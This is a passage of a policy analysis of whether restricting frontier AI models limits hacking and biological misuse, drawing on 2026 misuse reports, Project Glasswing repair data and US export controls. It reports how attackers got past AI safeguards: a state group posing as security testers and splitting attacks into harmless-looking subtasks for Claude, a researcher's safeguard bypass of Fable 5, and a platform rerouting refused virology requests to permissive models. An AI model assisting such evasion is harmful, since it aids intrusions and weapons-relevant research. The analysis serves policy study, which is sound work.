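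Delay could be most harmful during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers how the five levels would have applied in early 2020, when laboratories everywhere needed data on the new virus at once. The paper praises the proposal but speculates that it might have restricted much of that information. An emergency exemption could help if officials could grant it within hours and had decided beforehand who could grant it.

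Controls also cannot retract data already made public. GovAI says it is unclear whether biological models need new sensitive data to gain certain harmful abilities. If they do, protecting future measurements could delay those abilities for years. If existing data is enough, coding agents could speed up the remaining work, which is why GovAI wants developers of the most powerful biological models to verify their users as well.

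## What states and criminals have used

Premise 3 holds that the adversaries able to do the most serious harm can build their own models and would choose to. The best-documented state hacking campaign run with AI is evidence against the second part, because its operators used an American company's closed model when they could have downloaded an open-weight one.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

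Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a few of them. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data.

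People chose the targets, approved each break-in and decided what to take. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, and an operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the result. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes on review. Even if every hour of Claude's work needed 10 minutes of review, one person could supervise six jobs at once.

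The group built a scaffold rather than a model. This software divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and passed them to many copies of Claude. The hacking tools it connected to Claude were mostly ordinary open-source ones. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users differed from the rest more in how they organised the AI's work than in their technical skill.

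DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba had all published capable open-weight models by September 2025, and OpenAI had released gpt-oss-120b the month before. AISI later estimated that open-weight models of that period were six to ten months behind closed ones in hacking. To switch, the group would have had to accept a weaker model, find hardware and set up its own agent, but it would have gained secrecy. Because it used Claude, Anthropic could spend ten days mapping the operation, ban the accounts and warn the victims. The group seems to have thought that a better or more convenient model was worth the risk of detection.

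It may also have wanted a more reliable model. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. A weaker model's results would probably have needed more checking.

One campaign cannot show what state hackers prefer in general, and this one is poor evidence of how they respond to strong restrictions. The operators got past Claude's refusals by claiming to work for security companies that were testing defences. In the cost test, d was therefore small, and staying with Claude was the obvious choice. If Anthropic had withheld the model, as it later withheld Mythos, the group might have moved to an open-weight model within days. It may also have been running private models for more sensitive work. Anthropic named no victims and published few technical details, so outsiders cannot check much of its account.

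### Google's reports on state hackers

The table lists the main state-linked cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group's February and May 2026 reports on AI misuse. "Not named" means Google did not identify the model.

| State | Report | What the groups did | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | February | analysed flaws and planned tests against American targets, fixed code, profiled people in Pakistan | Gemini and, in one case, other tools |
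| China | May | searched router software for flaws, wrote software to manage a network that hides an attacker's location | Gemini |
| China (suspected) | May | ran automated hacking agents against a Japanese technology firm | not named |
| North Korea | February | profiled staff at defence companies in order to pose as recruiters | Gemini |
| North Korea | May | sent thousands of requests to analyse known flaws and test exploits | not named |
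| Iran | February | looked up email addresses, invented personas, translated messages, developed malware | Gemini and others |
| Russia | February | produced propaganda | Gemini |
| Russia (suspected) | May | padded malware with AI-written decoy code in attacks on Ukrainian organisations | not named |

Much of this is routine work that a good open-weight model could also do. As of February, Google had seen no state group gain a capability that fundamentally changed the threat. Without Gemini, most of these groups could have switched to a downloaded model and lost little except convenience.

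By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen hackers experimenting with a more specialised tool, a public add-on for Claude with records of more than 85,000 real software flaws that a Chinese bug-reporting site had collected between 2010 and 2016. When Claude reads new code, the add-on shows it relevant past cases so that it catches mistakes it might otherwise miss. This is the cheapest kind of specialised system, because its users train nothing and the data is free, but it still needs a capable general model.

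Chinese groups were also working hard to get access to closed models. One tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Another pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models behind a single relay, which spreads the cost and makes each user harder to trace. A group satisfied with its own private model would have had little reason to do this.

### A criminal zero-day from an unidentified model

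Google's May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes was developed with AI. Several well-known criminal groups were planning to use it in a mass attack. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check in a popular tool for managing servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group told the tool's maker about the flaw, and this may have stopped the attack before it began.

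Google inferred the use of AI from the exploit itself. The code was full of tutorial-style explanations and included a made-up, official-looking severity score. Google had high confidence that a model helped find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, but did not think the model was Gemini. It could have been another company's closed model or an open-weight model running on the criminals' own machine.

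The flaw was a logic error: the developer had written an exception that contradicted the rest of the login process. It didn't crash the program, so tools that watch for memory errors would have missed it, but a model that can read code and work out what the developer intended may notice the contradiction. Few organisations had Mythos that spring, so the criminals probably used something weaker. If so, withholding Mythos could not have prevented this exploit, and premise 2 held for this task. The exploit was much simpler than the browser exploits on which Mythos had its clearest lead.

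### Stolen access to closed models

Criminals and activists often get access to closed models by stealing the keys that identify paying customers. Anthropic's report of September 2026 describes a French-speaking activist who worked alone and ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The activist got into at least 14 of 42 targets. A thief's computing costs almost nothing because the key's owner pays for it, and the activity appears to come from the owner. This makes m close to zero in the cost test, and even a free open-weight model can cost more if the user rents a machine to run it.

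Another case shows how much some criminals want the best model, even though they could download a weaker one. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies stole production keys from an AI vendor, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The criminal was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen ways in, all of which failed.

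State hackers were still using Claude in 2026, after Anthropic had exposed the first campaign. One group, whose activity matches public reports on the Russian state hackers Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its software checked whether security products detected its malware, and if they did, had Claude modify the malware until it went undetected. The group did this with a general model by trying repeatedly, while Outflank had trained Dante-7B specifically for a similar job.

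A Chinese-speaking group, probably in the city of Changsha, used Claude around the clock to search security products and network equipment for flaws. Two of its members were undergraduates. One of its automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic does not say how many proved real. Anthropic classed the operation as espionage, but the group's hands-on break-ins were all against targets in China, so it is unclear whom it was working for.

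The hackers in all these cases used closed models that Anthropic sold widely, so the evidence doesn't cover attempts to replace withheld models.

### What users did when Anthropic refused

The clearest record of people looking for alternatives to a restricted model comes from biology. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work that could make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some at military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. According to Anthropic, the platform's developers then changed it so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. They also wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude.

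The developers do not seem to have considered building their own model. Their next-best option was an existing model from one of Anthropic's rivals, and switching took a little programming, some of which Claude did. Under the cost test, one company's restriction is worthless if an unrestricted rival model is equally good, but Anthropic does not say how good the rival models were. The developers also regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

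Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked a researcher outside the United States from using them to study how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher kept using Claude but had to rely on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the company's weakest models. Anthropic thinks the researcher got mainly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

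Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It found about 35 research efforts in a 30-day search of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, and most were ordinary civilian science. State laboratories evidently want frontier models for their daily work, and weapons programmes, if they exist, might want them for the same reasons.

### Tulongfeng

360's Tulongfeng, which combines several models with the company's own data on flaws, is the best-known public attempt to build a substitute for a withheld model. According to Red Hot Cyber's *China responds to the Anthropic Mythos* (2026), Zhou Hongyi argued when he presented it in June 2026 that copying Mythos would not work and that China needed a team of specialised agents rather than one extremely powerful AI. That may be sound engineering, but it is also what one would expect from a company that has no model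 as good as Mythos. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent behind.

360 claims that Tulongfeng has found 3,432 flaws, and that the Chinese government has confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 per cent. The rest may be real but unchecked, like most of the flaws Anthropic attributed to Mythos. 360's earlier figure of nearly 1,000 included flaws in Microsoft Office and in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents, according to Insurance Journal (2026). These counts show little about how useful the flaws are to an attacker, because one that gives control of a mail server can be worth more than hundreds that only crash a program.

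Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examined the earlier claims for Natto Thoughts, a research group that studies Chinese cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that some of the flaws came from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest where 360's researchers competed alongside their tools. Experts cautioned that Tulongfeng seems to speed up separate stages of research, according to OODA Loop's article of the same title, and others have disputed some of the finds. If people still have to connect the stages, Tulongfeng makes experts faster but does not replace them. Mythos, by contrast, could deliver a complete exploit to non-experts.

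A country with many experts may be able to tolerate that difference. Chinese law also requires people who find flaws to report them to the state, so 360's discoveries can reach government hackers even if the company never attacks anyone. Officials must already know about the 105 flaws they confirmed. Premise 3 is therefore at least partly true for China, because a company with close ties to the state has built a specialised system and the state can benefit from its results. But the company built that system largely from general models that trail the American ones.

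### Military projects and private models

The Chinese military's interest in automated hacking predates today's language models. *Robot Hacking Games* (2021), a study by Dakota Cary for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes Chinese contests, starting in 2017, in which programs competed to find, exploit and repair flaws without human help. The military took a growing part in hosting them. China modeled the contests on one that the Pentagon's research agency held in 2016.

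More recent purchasing suggests that the Chinese military prefers to adopt an existing model. Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen of that year's procurement notices from Chinese military bodies referred to DeepSeek, while one referred to Alibaba's Qwen. These notices show what buyers wanted, not whether it worked. But DeepSeek's models suit a military because it can run them on a closed network, where no foreign company can monitor their use or cut off access.

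Anthropic describes one military project that used both a frontier model and a private one. A Chinese defence researcher with links to the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences had Claude write software for planning how to jam radars and suppress air defences. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran a private model on an internal network and connected the finished software to it, so that model could work with the software without Anthropic being able to see.

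A consultant in Mali likewise used Claude to build a surveillance system for the country's intelligence service, but the system itself runs entirely on local models. It covers about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which stopped the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

In Russia, a small freelance team trained its own image-recognition model for a planned swarm of attack drones, using combat footage collected from the internet and a rented graphics processor. This is a true specialist model, and a small team could train it because recognising vehicles in video is a narrow task with plenty of data. But the team relied on Claude Code to write and test the software that would control the drones. Anthropic found evidence of tests in simulation and on real circuit boards, but not of a working swarm.

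The three projects complicate premise 3, which treats building a model as an alternative to using a frontier one. These builders used a frontier model to help them finish software that would later run without it. Restricting access to Claude could have slowed them while they were building, though the private model of 2026 might have done much of the programming too. It could not have affected the software once it was finished.

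Propagandists have gone further in running models themselves. Recorded Future, an American security company, reported in 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was writing its articles with uncensored versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on its own machines. The network had earlier used OpenAI's models. Llama 3 was far behind the frontier by then, but it was still capable enough to write fake local news stories.

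Other propagandists still use closed models for the same job. Anthropic found that a French advertising agency had used Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Most of the articles Anthropic identified attracted few real readers. The difficulty of finding an audience seems to limit the harm from this kind of work, so better models and restrictions on them make little difference.

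### What criminals buy

Xanthorox was a criminal AI tool that its sellers advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that could write malware, ransomware and fraudulent emails. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it ran on several commercial and third-party AI products, including Gemini, rather than on a specialist model the sellers had built. They had connected these products to open-source software and put their own name on the result. Google then shut down the accounts and projects it had traced to Xanthorox. It could not have shut down a model running on the sellers' own machines.

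The sellers evidently thought customers would pay for a private model, but they did not supply one. Google concluded from its monitoring of English- and Russian-language forums that criminals "struggle to develop custom models" and rely on established ones instead. Judging by the cost figures for specialist models, a small criminal business could afford the computing for a model like Dante-7B, but it probably has nobody with the expertise to train one. Reselling someone else's model needs only ordinary programming and a supply of accounts.

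Stolen access to AI models is now a trade. Criminals search public code, phone apps and poorly secured servers for keys belonging to AI companies' customers, then sell them to resellers who use each key until it stops working. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed buyers' requests to a different model. The group's software also stole the buyers' real Claude logins. The fraud worked only because many people wanted Claude in particular.

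Since Google's February report, open-weight models have given criminals another option. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that these models were approaching the hacking skill of the leading closed ones, and that underground markets were selling jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services. Xanthorox gives reason to doubt sellers' claims that their models are custom, but more of these claims may be true than in 2025, because a seller can now fine-tune or unlock a good open-weight model for a few hundred dollars.

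Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise to hacking frameworks that are now widely available, which attackers combine with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets software use a company's model, so the resellers are selling illicit access to closed models. The frameworks are scaffolds that security companies designed to test their customers' defences. The most prominent one was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

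In both routes that the NCSC names, criminals use a model and a scaffold that others built. They either download the model or buy stolen access to one. For most criminals, b is therefore the cost of running an open-weight model, and the cost of training a specialist model hardly matters. The rise began in the month that Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build complete exploits. The timing suggests the model may have contributed, but the frameworks were also spreading, and the NCSC does not single out any one model in its explanation.

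The attacks were unsophisticated. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools let attackers do nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already do. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Criminals can get that benefit from a model some months behind the frontier, so restricting the newest models would have prevented little of the rise. Better control of stolen access might have pushed some attackers onto open-weight models, where no developer would see them.

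### The cases nobody sees

Most of this evidence comes from companies that monitor their own services, so it over-represents people who misuse those services. Anthropic can see hackers who use Claude and Google can see those who use Gemini, but neither can see hackers who run DeepSeek's model on their own computers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this point about the 832 banned accounts in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), adding that skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being seen.

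The number of cases that developers report can't be used to estimate how many hacking groups use private models. Suppose there are 1,000 groups, of which 300 use closed models and 700 use private ones. If developers catch a third of the 300, they will report 100 cases. They will also report 100 cases if all 1,000 groups use closed models and developers catch one in ten.

Evidence from victims is less biased in this way but much scarcer, because an attack seldom shows which model the attacker used. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case in which investigators could prove that the attacker had used AI because the development software was left on a device they could examine. Many incidents leave no trace of AI in the records, and Sophos, which sells security products, believes that AI-assisted attacks are more common than any company can demonstrate. The code in Google's zero-day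 likewise showed that a model had helped, but not which one.

Even the known private models were discovered through the use of closed models. Anthropic learned about the military researcher's private model, the Malian system and the Russian drone team because all three also used Claude. Google could expose Xanthorox because it ran partly on Gemini. If a rival seller had trained its own model, Google's investigators would have had no accounts to trace. The known cases therefore over-represent builders who still needed outside help.

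Well-resourced state groups have used American closed models for serious espionage when open-weight ones were available, and others continued after Anthropic had publicly exposed the first. Whatever the hidden cases look like, this evidence refutes the strong version of premise 3, in which every capable adversary builds its own model, and it limits Saxe's claim that attackers avoid monitored models. The lengths to which some people went to get access are also good evidence of what they expected from it, since someone who attacks 30 companies in search of an unreleased model must expect it to be better than the free alternatives.

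The NCSC's finding draws on incidents that organisations across several sectors reported, whichever model the attackers used, including open-weight models that no developer monitors. It is the best evidence that criminals can already carry out common attacks without closed models.

The claim that states seldom build their own models does not survive. A state that had trained an excellent hacking model in secret would look, from outside, much like one that had not. Suppose that an analyst thinks there is an even chance that a certain state has such a model, and that outsiders would have had a 10 per cent chance of learning about it by now. Hearing nothing should lower the analyst's estimate only slightly:

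**(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.47**

Silence is more informative about criminal sellers, who have to advertise. If investigators would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding a powerful home-made model on the forums, finding none should lower an even chance to about 17 per cent:

**(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17**

These probabilities are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. Premise 3 is therefore hardest to test for major states, the actors for whom it matters most. Their known use of Claude and Gemini may be typical of their work or just the part they did not much mind exposing.

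## What restrictions have bought and cost

Some states may secretly run their own hacking models, which limits on Claude or GPT don't affect. A restriction can still be worthwhile if it delays other attackers long enough to make up for what defenders lose. Premise 4 is that restrictions don't achieve this. The 2026 restrictions provide a test of that premise, and their results varied.

### Who got Mythos first

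Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives defenders access to Mythos before anyone else. The programme began in April 2026 with about 50 participants, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more, including power, water and healthcare companies. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Everyone else was shut out, including most security researchers, small companies and governments.

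Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Partners that own their software could also repair it quickly. Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox flaws that Mythos found, and one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

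Some of these benefits did not come from restricting access. Mythos helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, but the bank could have done the same with a generally available model. Restricting access only adds time to fix flaws before attackers get the same ability.

### Repair rates

Repair has been much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table combines Anthropic's May figures, some of which Openwall (2026) quotes, with figures that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck collected about three months later.

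| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | Nearly five months into Glasswing |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 421 on Anthropic's dashboard, 202 in its detailed ledger |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been fixed. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before a flaw becomes public, some fix flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90 days have since passed for the flaws reported by May, but even on the higher count, maintainers had fixed only about a sixth of all reported flaws.

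Anthropic expected nearly 3,900 of the flaws it had found by May to prove both real and serious. The number of known fixes then rose by 324 in about 14 weeks, or 23 a week. Even if every fix went to a serious flaw, the rest would take:

**(3,900 − 421) ÷ 23 ≈ 150 weeks**

That is almost three years, while open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because some fixes go uncounted and Claude overrates the severity of flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. The security writer Bruce Schneier also found the low number of fixes suspicious and, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, criticised Anthropic for withholding the details.

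Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, explain why a better model speeds up finding more than fixing. They divide the work into searching for flaws (G), checking the reports (V), preparing fixes (R), and the maintainers' own review and release (T). If a search produces N reports and a share p of them are real, each accepted fix costs:

**(G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × p)**

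Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 reports contain 50 real flaws. If searching costs $100,000 and the other three stages together cost $80,000, each fix costs $3,600. A model that makes searching ten times cheaper only halves the cost per fix, to $1,800, because people still have to do the other three stages.

A less capable model that more people can use may therefore get more flaws fixed. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, which was on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These customers were companies repairing their own code, so they did not have to wait for volunteers. The flaws may have been less serious than those Mythos found, but the figure is good evidence that people who can make repairs are in short supply. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* has since announced grants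 for fixing open-source software.

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

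Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and saw Amazon's findings, also said the prompts supported defensive work. An adversary denied Fable 5 for these tasks could have switched to Kimi K2.7 and lost little.

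The government may have had another reason for the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a reported fear that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos, though the report relies on anonymous sources. If the fear was justified, the order may have had a benefit that the public evidence does not show.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The same day, OpenAI said it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity. It also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more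 than 99 per cent of the time but stops harmless programming requests more often than before.

Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that by 16 June nearly 150 security leaders had signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised it. The letter's central claim was that models like Mythos are good, but not uniquely good, at finding flaws and turning them into attacks. Experts also feared that developers would try to avoid punishment by removing skills defenders rely on, and the stricter filter suggests that they were partly right.

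The immediate damage was limited because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos said that withdrawing the established Opus 4.8 would have brought down company systems around the world. Few companies have a tested backup model. Stamos also complained that Anthropic could not tell how to get the order lifted because there was no written standard. By comparison, the manufacturer of a grounded aircraft knows which rule it has broken.

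For the tasks in Amazon's report, premise 4 is right about the directive, which denied attackers almost nothing and took the models away from every defender who had them.

### Dependence on another state's decision

Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy. They conclude that a state without its own frontier developer cannot count on keeping a tool it may come to need to defend power grids and hospitals. They see this as more a future danger than a present one, because most successful intrusions still exploit basic security failings.

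Some organisations were excluded for longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. Anthropic first restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. The next version, Mythos 5.1, was also available only to American organisations at launch.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or relying on open-weight ones. A group of British companies including BAE Systems has announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Stamos expects companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve. If customers shut out of American models pay Chinese developers for hosted models instead, those developers can afford to train and publish better ones, which attackers can also download. A restriction could then lower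 b, the price of the next-best route, though nobody has measured this effect.

### Vetted access and split models

OpenAI began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure on 7 May, a month after Glasswing began. A source told Axios that the model was roughly on a par with Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). The ordinary GPT-5.5 had already been on general sale for two weeks. In tests it came close to Mythos at much security work, though it was well behind at building exploits for defended software. Anthropic's restriction therefore kept similar flaw-finding skill from the public only briefly.

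OpenAI's own limits frustrated cyber defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that by August many defenders were getting frequent refusals from all the leading models, and that OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a less restricted model.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra. In expert tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer running it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, only a few testers could use the model for advanced security work, with other vetted defenders to follow. The testers included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's vetted programme, but OpenAI declined to tell Fortune (2026) which companies. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work.

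Astra refused 91.5 per cent of harmful hacking requests in OpenAI's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten attempts would still have a 59 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). OpenAI therefore also relies on filters outside the model and on identifying abusive accounts.

Anthropic now sells each of its most capable models in two forms, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. The table compares them with Astra, using Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and *Claude Mythos 5.2* and, for Astra's public limits, Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

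| Model | Released | Security work open to ordinary customers | Who could get more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | very little, as filters sent most requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 | Glasswing partners |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | between June and November 2026 | finding flaws, but not building exploits | a set of American organisations |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | November 2026 | limited by filters | vetted security teams and life scientists |
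| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | reviewing code, but not building exploits | selected testers, then more vetted defenders |

Letting customers use frontier models to find flaws but not to build exploits is a sensible compromise. Attackers can find flaws with cheaper models anyway, and frontier models have had their clearest lead in building exploits. Defenders can often repair a flaw without a working exploit, though they lose a way to prove that the flaw matters and to help busy maintainers decide what to fix first.

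Vetted defenders without access to Mythos lose less capability than one might expect. On two of Anthropic's security tests, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off scored eight or nine percentage points below Mythos 5.2.

### Saxe's case and the reply

Saxe published his case against restriction on 1 July, the day Fable 5 returned. He argues that publicly available hacking skill is not obviously dangerous, because defenders can use it too and the outcome depends on who adopts it faster. He expects defenders to adopt it faster, partly because they are already losing and so have more reason to change than attackers who can break in without AI. He adds that AI that can help deceive people has been available for years without transforming how attackers work.

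Saxe concludes that developers should sell their best closed models widely and watch for abuse, since attackers can use open-weight models anyway. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models. He concedes that this would help attackers work in secret, but thinks it would be worse if Chinese-controlled models ran commands on servers throughout the democracies. Preventing the spread of these skills would require the United States and China to cooperate more closely than they have on Taiwan or climate change. He notes that the predicted crisis has not arrived, and urges defenders to use AI on basic problems such as outdated software and missing login checks.

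Saxe's argument depends on whether defenders are faster than attackers. Customers patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, which supports him, but the open-source backlog counts against him. His observation that no crisis had arrived is weaker evidence. He made it while Mythos was still restricted and before any open-weight model could build complete exploits, so the restriction may have helped prevent one. Since then, the NCSC has seen an increase in AI-assisted attacks, which exploit the basic weaknesses that Saxe wants defenders to fix.

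Anthropic makes the main case for giving defenders access first. It agrees with Saxe that many companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos. But it argues that finding flaws has become easy and fixing them has not yet, so releasing such a model without safeguards would let almost anyone exploit flawed software until repairs catch up. In May it said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent this.

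According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and by convention users then have about 45 days to install the patch before the details become public. A maintainer who heard of a flaw on 1 May could therefore expect most users to be protected by the end of June, about two months before Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can build exploits. Users had no such protection from flaws still in Anthropic's queue in September, and over 90 per cent of the suspected flaws had not yet reached a maintainer. Glasswing's head start was therefore valuable to companies that could fix their own code, but much less so to volunteer maintainers.

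### Keeping defenders out and keeping attackers out

Most of the complaints in 2026 came from defenders who had lost access. The letter's signatories, the security teams whose requests were refused and the allied governments would have had the same complaint even if the restrictions had stopped every attacker. Developers can address these complaints by giving more defenders access, making filters more accurate and publishing the rules for access. Anthropic did some of this with Fable 5.1, whose filters interrupt a typical programming session about 60 per cent less often than Fable 5's did. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, and objects mainly that nobody has agreed who sets the tiers or how an excluded user can appeal.

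Saxe's claim that attackers will use open-weight models is a separate objection. It would apply even if every defender had Mythos, and better vetting cannot address it.

The two objections, which critics sometimes combine, weaken each other. If cheaper models are good enough for attackers, they are usually good enough for defenders, who then lose little by being denied the frontier model. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* quotes Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's head of security, as saying that companies denied access to Mythos could run an older model on their code and still find plenty of flaws. AISLE, which combines closed and open-weight models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview found one. Restricting a frontier model does little good or harm when such substitutes exist. Both effects are largest when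 the model can do something that no other model can.

### Evidence of prevented harm

Neither Anthropic's update on Glasswing nor OpenAI's announcement about Astra describes an attack that the restriction itself prevented. Such attacks would be hard to document because people who abandon an attack rarely explain why.

The clearest proof that restrictions prevented an attack would be a case in which an attacker sought a restricted model, couldn't get it, had no equal substitute, and then abandoned the attack or failed at it. The case of the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in search of an unreleased Claude model comes close, but Anthropic does not report what attack the criminal would have carried out with it.

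Repair records could provide evidence on a larger scale. If defenders patch a flaw that Mythos found, and attackers later find it with another model and try it on patched machines, the head start will have prevented break-ins. Other people do find the same flaws, since Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. But Anthropic had updated its ledger only twice, in bulk, so its publication dates for findings are unreliable, and its counts of fixes are inconsistent.

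Researchers could also compare attacks before and after an equally capable model becomes freely available. AI-assisted attacks rose after GLM-5.3 came out, but the rise could have other causes. A sudden increase in attacks using newly discovered flaws would be much stronger evidence.

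## Controls that reach purpose-built models

A hacking unit that downloads GLM-5.3 and trains it on its own machines needs nothing from Anthropic or OpenAI, so neither company can stop it by denying access. Governments and companies can still try to limit its supply of chips and base models, or make its attacks fail.

### Compute thresholds

Some AI laws impose duties on developers whose training runs exceed a set number of operations. The European Union's main threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the AI Act's text as of July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model above that level has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below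 it as a systemic risk.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that poses a systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other model, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

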